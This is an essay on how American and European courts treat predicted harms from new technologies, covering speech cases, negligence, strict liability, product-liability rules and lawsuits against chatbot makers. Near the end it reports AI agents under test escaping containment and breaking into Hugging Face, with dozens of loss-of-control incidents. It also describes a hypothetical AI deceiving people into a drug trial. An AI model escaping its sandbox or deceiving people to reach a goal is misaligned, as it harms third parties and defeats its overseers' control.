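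In April 1995, six days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, someone posted an advertisement on America Online for T-shirts with jokes about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" and gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with the advertisement. He received death threats, and by the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. America Online removed the first message after he complained, but more appeared. He sued the company for being too slow to remove the messages.

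Zeran argued that Section 230 protected publishers but not distributors. Under older law, a bookseller can be liable for selling a book he knows is defamatory, and America Online knew about the messages because Zeran had told the company. The federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states rejected this argument in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson reasoned that a service facing liability after every complaint would find it easier to delete a message than to investigate it, so anyone could silence a critic by complaining. Services would also avoid looking for harmful messages, since finding one would create a duty to act.

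In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit put the predicted benefit of a freer internet ahead of an injury that had already happened and that nobody doubted. Judge Wilkinson attributed this choice to Congress, but Section 230 does not mention distributors, and he relied partly on his own prediction of how online services would behave to decide what the statute meant. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in 2020 that courts had read the statute's immunity too broadly.

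Copyright law allows a rough test of Wilkinson's prediction. In 1998 Congress protected online services from copyright claims over their users' posts, on condition that they remove material after the owner complains. YouTube and many other sites still grew under that rule, so liability after notice does not necessarily stop people from running such services. But Wilkinson was right about careless deletion. In 2016, researchers who examined a large set of copyright complaints found that nearly 30% were of questionable validity. Defamation complaints would probably be worse, because a moderator can compare two videos but can seldom tell whether an accusation is true.

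Reviews, forums and video sites developed quickly under Section 230, and so did harassment that victims could not get removed. The European Union chose a notice-based rule in 2000 and also has a busy internet, though most of the largest platforms are American. The two markets differ in too many other ways, including investment and language, to credit Section 230 with the whole gap.

### Testing the studies on violent games

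In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The Supreme Court struck the law down by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Five justices applied strict scrutiny, and Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for them, closely examined the research on the games' effects.

California relied mainly on the work of the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few colleagues. It conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors, but argued that legislators could predict one from competing studies. Scalia replied that the state carried the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice". He found several weaknesses in the studies:

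- They mostly showed a correlation, and aggressive children may simply prefer violent games.
- The effects were small and short-lived. In some experiments, children made louder noises in the few minutes after playing a violent game than after a nonviolent one. In another, players were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore".
- Anderson had testified that the effects were about the same size as those of violence on television, and that he had found similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons and even from a picture of a gun.

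California had not restricted cartoons or pictures of guns, which made Scalia doubt that the state was really pursuing the interest it claimed.

Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, listed well over a hundred articles on whether violent video games harm children. He wrote that most judges, including himself, lacked the expertise to say which researchers were right. He would have deferred to the legislature because bodies such as the American Academy of Pediatrics saw a risk. His strongest point concerns scale. In a 2010 review, Anderson and others put the correlation between violent games and aggressive behaviour at about 0.19. Squaring it gives roughly 0.036, so the games would account for less than 4% of the variation in aggression between players. That is very little for one child, but it might still matter to a public health official when multiplied by tens of millions of children. Scalia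 wanted proof that the games caused the harm, which a correlation does not provide, however many children are involved.

Later evidence has favoured the majority. Arrests of American minors for violent crime fell by well over half between the mid-1990s and 2020, while the games became much more popular and realistic. A 2019 study of about 1,000 British teenagers, with an analysis plan published in advance, found no link between violent games and aggressive behaviour. Neither result rules out a small effect. In a separate opinion, Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the law should be struck down because it was too vague, but warned against assuming that new games were no different from books.

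### Forecasts that were enough

California had taken its argument about prediction from a dispute over cable television. The Cable Act of 1992 required cable companies to set aside some of their channels for local broadcast stations. According to MTSU's *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, these "must-carry" rules were meant to ensure that broadcast television survived. Cable companies objected that the government was choosing what they transmitted.

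According to the Justice Department's brief in *Cablevision Sys. Corp. v. FCC*, Congress held three years of hearings and found a "substantial likelihood" that cable companies would drop local stations and seriously endanger free television. Most of this harm had not yet happened. In 1994 the Supreme Court decided that the rules requiring cable companies to carry local stations were content-neutral and called for intermediate scrutiny. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that judges owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictive judgments, since legislators often have to act before complete evidence exists. But the justices wanted more evidence and sent the case back, and the parties spent 18 months collecting it.

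In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold must-carry rules, which required cable systems to carry local broadcast stations. The Court said judges only had to make sure that Congress had drawn "reasonable inferences based on substantial evidence". The cable companies argued that only 31 broadcast stations had gone off the air in the years without must-carry rules, while 263 new ones had opened. Justice Kennedy answered that there was also evidence that cable companies had refused to carry hundreds of stations. The burden on the companies was also light, since about 94% of cable systems had not had to drop any programming.

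In her dissent in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC*, available on the O'Connor Institute's page for the case, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that judges owe Congress deference but said they have an "independent duty" to test its findings. The majority's test is easy to pass, since even a forecast with a 30% chance of coming true can be a reasonable inference. Nobody learned what would have happened to broadcast stations without the must-carry rules. Viewers later moved to satellite and streaming, and Cablevision, a cable company, argued that this competition had removed the reason for the rules, but the Supreme Court declined to hear its case in 2010.

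*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) went much further, because the law at issue restricted speech for what it communicated. Federal law forbids giving "material support", including training and expert advice, to a foreign organisation that the government has designated as terrorist. The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) was fighting the Turkish state, and an American human rights group wanted to teach it how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Court held, six to three, that the government could punish this teaching.

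In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project, Chief Justice John Roberts predicted that the PKK might use negotiations to buy time, and that training it in peaceful advocacy would make it look legitimate, free its resources for violence, and strain relations with Turkey. He thought demanding hard proof was impractical because the law was meant to prevent harm and information about such groups is scarce. Justice Breyer objected in dissent that the government had no evidence that the training would lead to violence, and asked how a group could convert legal training into weapons. Roberts's forecast can't be checked because nobody gave the training. The PKK announced in 2025 that it would disband, after its imprisoned leader told it to.

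The same approach decided the case of TikTok, a short-video app with 170 million American users. In 2024 Congress gave its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the American operation or have the app banned in the United States. The government argued that China could demand the data TikTok collected, including phone contacts and private messages, and could secretly change which videos Americans saw.

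*TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) upheld the law, with all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreeing on the result. Their unsigned opinion applied intermediate scrutiny because it relied on the danger to users' data, which was unrelated to the content of videos. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to spy. The justices replied that Congress was entitled to make predictive judgments and that China had spent years gathering data on Americans. Even if China had not yet used TikTok in this way, they wrote, the company had not shown that it was unreasonable to infer that China might. Uncertainty about the evidence therefore counted against the speaker, although in *Brown* it had counted against the state.

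The Supreme Court's TikTok opinion urged caution about "new technologies with transformative capabilities" and quoted an old warning that judges should take care not to "embarrass the future". The justices therefore limited their reasoning to TikTok, but they did not treat the warning as a reason to protect the app. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the outcome but doubted that the law was content-neutral. He was glad that the majority had not endorsed the argument about secret manipulation, since an editor's choices can look like manipulation to people who dislike them. He also acknowledged that predicting what a foreign adversary will do requires "large elements of prophecy".

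TikTok went dark for a few hours and then returned (Wiggin and Dana, *Supreme Court Update*, 2025). President Trump put off enforcing the law for a year, until a joint venture in which ByteDance kept just under 20% took charge of American users' data in January 2026. The delay is hard to reconcile with the urgency of the case, which left the justices about two weeks to read the briefs and rule. It is weaker evidence about the danger itself, because the public would probably not know if China had obtained the data.

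### Old findings about a changing medium

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court revisited the facts that Stevens relied on in *Reno* in 1997. A Texas law requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Adults have a right to see much of that material, and the websites argued that *Reno* and a 2004 ruling, *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union*, required strict scrutiny. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law 6–3.

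In the majority opinion, excerpted in the textbook chapter *Unprotected Categories*, Thomas reasoned that states may keep such material from children and may therefore ask for proof of age, as a shop does. He considered the burden on adults only incidental. He added that it would be "misleading in the extreme" to assume that the two earlier rulings addressed today's internet. By 2024, 95% of American teenagers had access to a smartphone, and one of the websites in the case had published 1.36 million hours of new video in 2019. Thomas did not overrule *Reno* but distinguished it, mainly on the ground that the 1996 act had worked as a ban because age checks were not practical at the time.

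Justice Elena Kagan's dissent accepted that the danger to children might well have grown. But she would have considered the new facts under strict scrutiny, asking whether Texas had an equally effective method that burdened adults less. She thought the law might pass that test. Some adults would stay away for fear that a website might sell, leak or have to hand over a record of what they watched. The trial judge had also found that the age checks would cost a website at least $40,000 for every 100,000 visitors.

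Kagan has the better account of how judges should respond to changes in technology. If phones make the harm worse and software makes age checks easier, a judge can count both under the same test rather than adopt a gentler one. The Supreme Court took this approach in 2004. Its record on the second federal law, which covered commercial websites, was more than five years old, so it left the law on hold and sent the case back for updated facts. In 2007 the trial judge found that filters still worked better than the law would, and the law never took effect. In his stronger argument, which does not depend on technology, Thomas feared that strict scrutiny would put in doubt the long-standing rules that require shops to check ages before selling pornography.

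The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) also notes that the test was less demanding than the one from 2004. Early evidence on whether such laws work is mixed. A 2025 study found that in states that adopted them, searches for the largest website that complied fell by about half, but searches for a big rival that did not comply rose by nearly half, and searches for software that hides a user's location rose by about a quarter.

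### What separates the rulings

| Case | Who made the forecast | National security? | Effect on speech | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reno (1997) | Congress, with almost no hearings | No | Direct, a criminal ban on some content | Law fell |
| Turner (1997) | Congress, after three years of hearings | No | Indirect, cable companies had to carry extra channels | Upheld |
| Holder (2010) | Congress and the State Department | Yes | Direct, a criminal ban on some advice | Upheld |
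| Brown (2011) | California's legislature, on disputed studies | No | Direct, a ban on selling some content to minors | Law fell |
| TikTok (2025) | Congress, after years of negotiation by officials | Yes | Indirect in form, but it could close the app | Upheld |
| Paxton (2025) | Texas's legislature, with the harm undisputed | No | Partial, adults had to prove their age | Upheld |

Elected legislators made the forecast in every case, so this explains little about why the rulings differed. How much they had studied the issue may matter more. Congress had studied cable television and TikTok for years, whereas a senator complained in 1995 that his colleagues had gone into internet regulation "willy-nilly". But judges tend to praise the legislative record when they have another reason to uphold a law, and Justice Breyer thought California's record was good.

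How directly a law restricts speech explains most of these outcomes. The indirect restrictions survived, but only one of the three direct ones did, in *Holder*, which involved national security. According to Thomas in *Paxton*, *Holder* is the only case in which the Court has held that a speech law triggered strict scrutiny and satisfied it.

The government does not always win when it cites national security. In 1971 it asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, warning that publication would do grave damage. The justices refused by six votes to three. Potter Stewart and Byron White, both in the majority, said they could not find that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to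 national security from the publication. The government was trying to block publication in advance, the kind of restriction American judges distrust most, and it had to convince the justices themselves that the harm would occur.

### A presumption against predicted harm

The law professor Stuart Benjamin proposed a general rule much like Stewart's. In *Proactive Legislation and the First Amendment* (2000), he argues that judges should presume a law invalid if it restricts speech to prevent a harm that has not yet happened. The government could overcome the presumption only if a court decided for itself that substantial and effectively irreparable harm was likely.

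Benjamin recognises why legislators want to act early. A new industry has no entrenched habits to undo, so a small rule can have a large effect. Senator James Exon, who wrote the Communications Decency Act's criminal provisions, said that the internet would one day overtake newspapers and television and that it was therefore time for "some restrictions or guidelines". But if the government acts before a harm appears, nobody can know whether the harm would have come. Society can live with unnecessary rules for most products, but Benjamin thinks speech is different because the Constitution singles it out and because governments have their own motives for limiting it.

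He distrusts the forecasts of both legislators and judges, and does not claim that judges forecast better, so he wants both to agree before a law can restrict speech. Suppose that 10 of 100 new kinds of media are dangerous, and that legislators and judges each recognise 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly condemn 30% of the harmless ones. Legislators acting alone would restrict 8 dangerous media and 27 harmless ones. If judges had to agree independently, about 6 dangerous media and 8 harmless ones would be restricted. The rule would prevent 19 mistaken restrictions and let through between one and two more real dangers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the dangers are, and the gain would be smaller in practice because judges and legislators often listen to the same experts.

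Under this rule, the must-carry law would have been hard to defend, since Congress could have waited to see how many stations closed and then helped the rest. The TikTok law is a closer case. The harm would be irreparable, because China could not be made to give back data it had already copied, but the justices decided only that Congress could reasonably think the harm was likely.

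## Liability after harm has happened

Judges who distrust forecasts have an easier task once a technology has hurt somebody, because nobody needs to predict the injury any more. The victim can sue under *tort law*, the rules that make people pay for wrongful injuries. In most cases, though, the judge or jury must still ask whether, before the accident, the risk was worth taking. How much the technology's value counts in that decision depends on which rule the victim relies on.

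### The cost of a precaution

Most victims sue for *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand turned the idea into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 a barge full of flour broke loose from a pier in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank. A tug's crew had handled the mooring lines badly, but the man in charge of the barge had been away for 21 hours, and Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept somebody aboard. He called the probability of an accident *P*, the resulting loss *L* and the burden of the precaution *B*. The owner is negligent if

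B < P × L.

Hand thought that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have had someone on board during working hours.

Suppose an unattended barge carrying $100,000 of goods has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sinking each day. The expected loss is $100 a day. A watchman who would prevent half of these accidents is worth $50 a day. An owner who fails to hire one is negligent at a price of $10 a day, but not at $80.

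The burden of a precaution includes any good that it prevents. In the invented water case, doctors cannot screen for the fatal reaction, so the only way to save the 100 victims is to withhold the treatment, which gives up an expected 1,000 lives. The company is not negligent, and the victims' families get nothing. Negligence law also counts a chance of a benefit. Under the Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, courts should consider the social value of the person's goal, the chance that the conduct would achieve it, and whether a less dangerous method would have done as well. A 10% chance of ending an infection therefore counts, although the company could never prove that its treatment would work.

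Someone hurt by a product can also argue that its design was defective. Many courts then compare the product with a safer version. If a chatbot could recognise a child in distress and refer the child to a person who can help, the safer version would keep almost everything that people value in chatbots. The developer then has to defend leaving out the safeguard and can't rely on the general benefits of AI, much as Ross couldn't rely on the benefits of its search engine once the judges saw that Ross could have built it without the headnotes. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a victim shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

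### Losses too large to pay

Suppose a company worth $500 million can remove a risk by spending $2 million on a safeguard. If the risk is a 1 in 10 chance of doing $50 million of damage, the expected harm (*P* × *L*) is $5 million. The company would expect to pay that much in damages, so it buys the safeguard. If the risk is instead a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 million, 20 times as much. But the company can lose only the $500 million it has, so it would expect to pay only $50,000 ($500 million ÷ 10,000), and the safeguard looks like a waste of money to its shareholders.

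Hand's formula gives the right answer in both cases, but in the second the threat of paying damages fails to deter. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in the 1980s as the "judgment proof" problem. Damages also can't deter a disaster that kills everyone, because no court would be left to award them.

Congress faced a version of this problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to carry insurance and capped total liability for one accident, originally at $560 million. People living near planned reactors argued that the cap was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), accepting that an accident costing more was very unlikely and that Congress had promised to act if one happened. Nine months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers paid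 about $71 million, well within the cap. Compensation for the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan has exceeded 10 trillion yen (tens of billions of dollars), which the plant's owner could pay only with the government's help.

### Dynamite, tigers and value to the community

Some activities make a person liable without any carelessness, a rule called *strict liability*. Section 520 of the Second Restatement (1977) asks courts to consider six factors when deciding whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous":

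1. how high the risk of harm is,
2. how great the harm is likely to be,
3. whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk,
4. how uncommon the activity is,
5. whether the place is unsuitable for it, and
6. how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The Second Restatement illustrates its sixth factor with a town that depends on making cement, where a court might treat cement plants as normal despite the harm their dust does. A court using this factor can excuse a company because other people profit from what it does. That is odd, since strict liability makes a company pay for harm without forbidding the activity. In *Boomer*, a real case about a cement plant, the New York judges considered the plant valuable and still made its owner pay. The Third Restatement later dropped the sixth factor, and its test requires only that the activity be uncommon and leave a highly significant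 risk even when everyone is careful. Courts in many states still use the older list.

The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that courts should treat the development of frontier AI like "housing wild animals or blasting dynamite". The third factor supports him, because nobody yet knows how to make the most capable systems reliably safe. The fourth, how common the activity is, is less clear, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots but only a handful of companies train frontier models. Under the sixth, developers could present their forecasts of medicines and discoveries, and the judge would have to decide how much an unproved benefit is worth to the community, without guidance from the Restatement.

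Strict liability would also relieve victims of the difficult task of identifying a precaution that the developer should have taken, which negligence law requires. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil counts the need to prove negligence as one of two main shortfalls in current law, along with its tight limits on punitive damages.

### Products that nobody can make safe

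Section 402A of the Second Restatement, from 1965, makes sellers strictly liable for defective products. Its *comment k* makes an exception for products that are useful but unavoidably unsafe. The drafters' example was the rabies vaccine of the time, which could cause serious injury but prevented a disease that was almost always fatal. A seller who prepares such a product properly and warns of its dangers does not owe damages merely because it hurt someone. Comment k treats uncertain benefits unusually generously, since it also covers experimental drugs whose safety nobody can yet assure, if the experience so far justifies selling them.

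California's Supreme Court applied the idea to all prescription drugs in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), fearing that strict liability would keep companies from developing new ones. It pointed to Bendectin, a morning sickness medicine whose maker withdrew it in 1983 because insurance cost nearly as much as the drug earned. The example has held up well, since scientists did not find that Bendectin caused birth defects, and the same combination of ingredients returned to American pharmacies in 2013. But while the court was concerned with future drugs, *Brown* itself was about DES, a hormone that doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriage and that caused a rare cancer in some of their daughters. A controlled trial had found in 1953 that DES did not prevent miscarriages, yet doctors kept prescribing it until the 1970s.

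Under comment k, injured people get nothing if the seller did everything properly. In 1986 Congress created a fund to compensate people injured by childhood vaccines. A small tax on each dose finances the fund, which has paid out more than $5 billion. A similar tax on the water treatment would compensate the 100 families without stopping the treatment. The vaccine fund works because vaccine injuries are rare and fairly steady, so officials can estimate next year's claims from last year's. They could not set a tax this way for a disaster that has never happened.

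### Europe's development-risk defence

The European Union's 1985 directive on defective products made manufacturers liable without proof of negligence, but it gave them a *development-risk defence*. A manufacturer avoids liability by proving that, when it put the product on the market, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Member states could choose not to allow this defence. The EU's highest court held in 1997 that the defence depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, not on what the industry usually knows.

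The two systems treat known dangers in opposite ways. Comment k protects a seller who knows of a risk, warns about it and cannot remove it. The European defence covers only risks that nobody could have discovered. In 2001 the English High Court ruled for 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The blood service could not have detected the virus in a particular bag, but it knew that some bags were infected, so the defence failed. AI developers that publish warnings about their systems may be unable to use the European defence for the same reason.

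A new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. For software, it makes several changes:

- Software counts as a product, including AI systems and programs that people use over the internet. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity does not.
- A manufacturer that can still update a product is liable for defects that its updates cause, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.
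- Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.
- Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology is still too complex for the victim to prove the case, and the victim shows that a defect or its causal role is likely, the court must presume it and the company has to disprove it.
- Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of private data.

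The development-risk defence is still available, though member states may exclude it in some circumstances. But the manufacturer must now also show that nobody could have discovered the defect while the product remained under the manufacturer's control. If a company learns of a danger six months after releasing a chatbot it still controls, it can no longer defend itself by showing that it did not know about the danger at release.

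The directive also removes the old option of capping a manufacturer's total liability, but that does not help claimants if the manufacturer runs out of money. Only individuals can claim under it, so a business must use other laws if an AI agent damages its systems. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims over AI but withdrew it in 2025.

### Chatbots and social media on trial

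In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company's app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. Her claims included negligence, defective design and failure to warn. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it, and declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech. That November the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. No jury considered whether the design was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's rulings.

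In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million, plus another $3 million in punitive damages. It did not have to decide whether social media does more good than harm overall. Her lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay because Section 230 shields platforms from liability for what users post. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the judge denied both companies a new trial and both appealed.

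New Mexico used a different theory, *public nuisance*, which is unreasonable interference with rights that the whole community shares. In March a jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the harm but refused to make it redesign its recommendation algorithms, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026). MLex's summary (2026) quotes him as writing that his decision "does not seek to close or demolish Meta's platforms". He did order new safeguards, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that the safeguards have no deadline, that nobody yet knows how well they would work, and that Meta said it would appeal.

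A larger trial, in a case brought by state attorneys general, began in a federal court in Oakland that August and ended in a settlement within ten days. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to restrict teenagers' use at night. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, explain that $12 billion of this is guaranteed and that most of the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting equivalent limits. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The states had argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions, as Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement* (2026) notes, so even a small chance of losing gave Meta good reason to settle, whether or not the states could have proved that its design harmed teenagers.

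Settlements change what companies do but set no precedent. In *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, the law professor Alicia Solow-Niederman (2024) argues that lawsuits already regulate AI in practice, and that they bring out information about private systems and put neglected problems on the public agenda. She worries that judges may draw general rules from unrepresentative facts, since a few courts hear most of the cases and the parties do not speak for everyone affected.

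### The states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT on June 1, 2026. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability, deceptive practices and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with suits in their own courts on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the main charge as deception. The states allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe while it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also object to how the company collected children's data, and Iowa has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents.

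Deception is a convenient theory for a state because a judge can decide whether the company's safety claims were misleading without weighing ChatGPT's benefits against its harms. Florida's negligence claim is more likely to involve that weighing.

OpenAI told Florida that it keeps training ChatGPT to recognise distress and direct people to real help (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). It told the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It also said it would work with them on rules for the whole industry, not just one company (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

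On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over an incident in its research. In July, AI agents that the company was testing for cybersecurity skills had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta sued under California's unfair competition law and for public nuisance. He seeks civil penalties, the surrender of profits and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices.

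Hugging Face said the agents reached only five customer datasets and affected no other customer-facing models or applications. California Attorney General Bonta is more concerned about what could happen next. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". A private group that sued in federal court over that fear alone would have trouble establishing standing. But Bonta is suing for the state in state court over an incident that has already happened, and nuisance law allows a judge to order the company to remove a continuing danger.

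When deciding whether conduct is a nuisance, California judges weigh the gravity of its harm against its social usefulness. Bonta accepts that AI could bring scientific breakthroughs and economic growth, but only if companies develop it safely. In his view, the court should judge the testing of dangerous models without adequate containment, which has far less value than AI as a whole. OpenAI will presumably answer that it has to test dangerous abilities in order to understand them. Bonta also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames poor safeguards. That would help him show negligence, but it would weaken any later claim that such testing is abnormally dangerous, because the third factor in that test is whether care could have prevented the harm.

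His evidence of foreseeability includes OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade. He would have had less evidence against a company that had kept quiet. The investigation did bring out information, as Solow-Niederman would expect. OpenAI told the state about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, only 27 of which it had disclosed publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

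OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Pusateri's first point is a weak legal defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand ruled against the owner of tugs that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Hand held that a whole industry may lag in adopting available safeguards. OpenAI would have a stronger defence if it could show that no available safeguard would have contained the agents.

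The penalties may be small, depending on how a judge counts violations. The law allows $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and California is suing two OpenAI entities. Counting each of 80 incidents as one violation would bring the total to $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2), while counting each of a million misled customers would bring it to $5 billion. An order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more.

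Public nuisance claims have had mixed results against companies whose products harm whole populations. In 2017, a California appeals court held that former makers of lead paint had to help clean up old houses because they had promoted the paint for homes while knowing its dangers. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021, however, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers because it thought the state was stretching nuisance law too far.

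### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Weil wants companies to pay for disasters they risked but did not cause, which none of these suits would require. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he starts from the judgment-proof problem, noting that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where compensation would be impossible. His example in *Noema* is an AI system that kills a million people. The compensation would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the company has no financial reason to care whether the toll is one million or ten million.

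His remedy is to collect the money earlier, through *punitive damages*, which courts award on top of compensation. They would apply when an AI system causes a smaller harm that was a near miss for something much worse. His example is a system that runs a trial of a risky drug and, when it cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, deceives people into taking part. Some of them fall ill, and the developer can afford to compensate them. But the episode shows that the developer released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable one might have done far more damage.

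Weil's aim, explained in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is that developers should expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. In the simplest version of the calculation,

punitive damages = (chance of catastrophe × loss) ÷ chance of the smaller harm.

Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 5 chance it will first cause a smaller, related accident. Under Weil's proposal, the court should award $1 billion ÷ 0.2, or $5 billion, when that accident happens. Before release, the developer would then expect to pay 0.2 × $5 billion = $1 billion, so it would spend up to that much to remove the risk. Weil combines this with strict liability and with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according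 to the announcement of a talk at Harvard College (2026).

American law does not currently allow awards like this. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional, and that a jury may not punish a company for harming people who are not in the case. If the smaller accident did $50 million of damage, an award of nine times that would be $450 million, far short of $5 billion. Weil's best precedent is *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But that potential loss would have fallen on the same victim, while an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the lawsuit.

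Even if a legislature changed the law, a jury would need a figure for the chance of catastrophe, because the award depends directly on it. In the example, the correct award is $500 million if the true chance is 1 in 100,000 and $50 billion if it is 1 in 1,000. The judge in *Musk v. Altman* would not let an expert relay other people's estimates of that chance. Weil hopes that technical researchers can narrow the range.

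Developers might also prevent the small accidents without making catastrophe any less likely. Suppose a developer patched its system so that the chance of a smaller accident fell from 1 in 5 to 1 in 50, but the expected loss from catastrophe stayed at $1 billion. If a court still awarded $5 billion, the developer's expected payment would be only $100 million. To keep it at $1 billion, the court would have to know about the change and award $50 billion, which many developers could not pay. The patch would also prevent most of the accidents that warn everyone else. Weil acknowledges this danger in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes setting the damages mainly by how far preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger one, so that developers gain little from superficial fixes, but courts would then have to estimate that relationship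 as well.

Weil also concedes that some catastrophes might come without warning, leaving no earlier case in which courts could have awarded damages. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he adds that courts could not feasibly hold the first laboratory to reach a new capability liable for harm done by rivals who hurried to catch up.

His proposal can also discourage the release of systems that mostly benefit people who do not pay for them. Suppose the same system would earn its developer $500 million, give other people $3 billion in benefits they do not pay for, and cause $1 billion in expected harm. Society would gain $2.5 billion from its release, but a developer that has to pay $1 billion to earn $500 million will not release it. Under Carroll Towing, a court would count the $3 billion as part of the burden of holding the system back, but under strict liability it would not. A government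 could correct this with a subsidy, which a judge cannot order in a tort case. If the $3 billion is only the developer's forecast, the government would have to decide how much to trust it.

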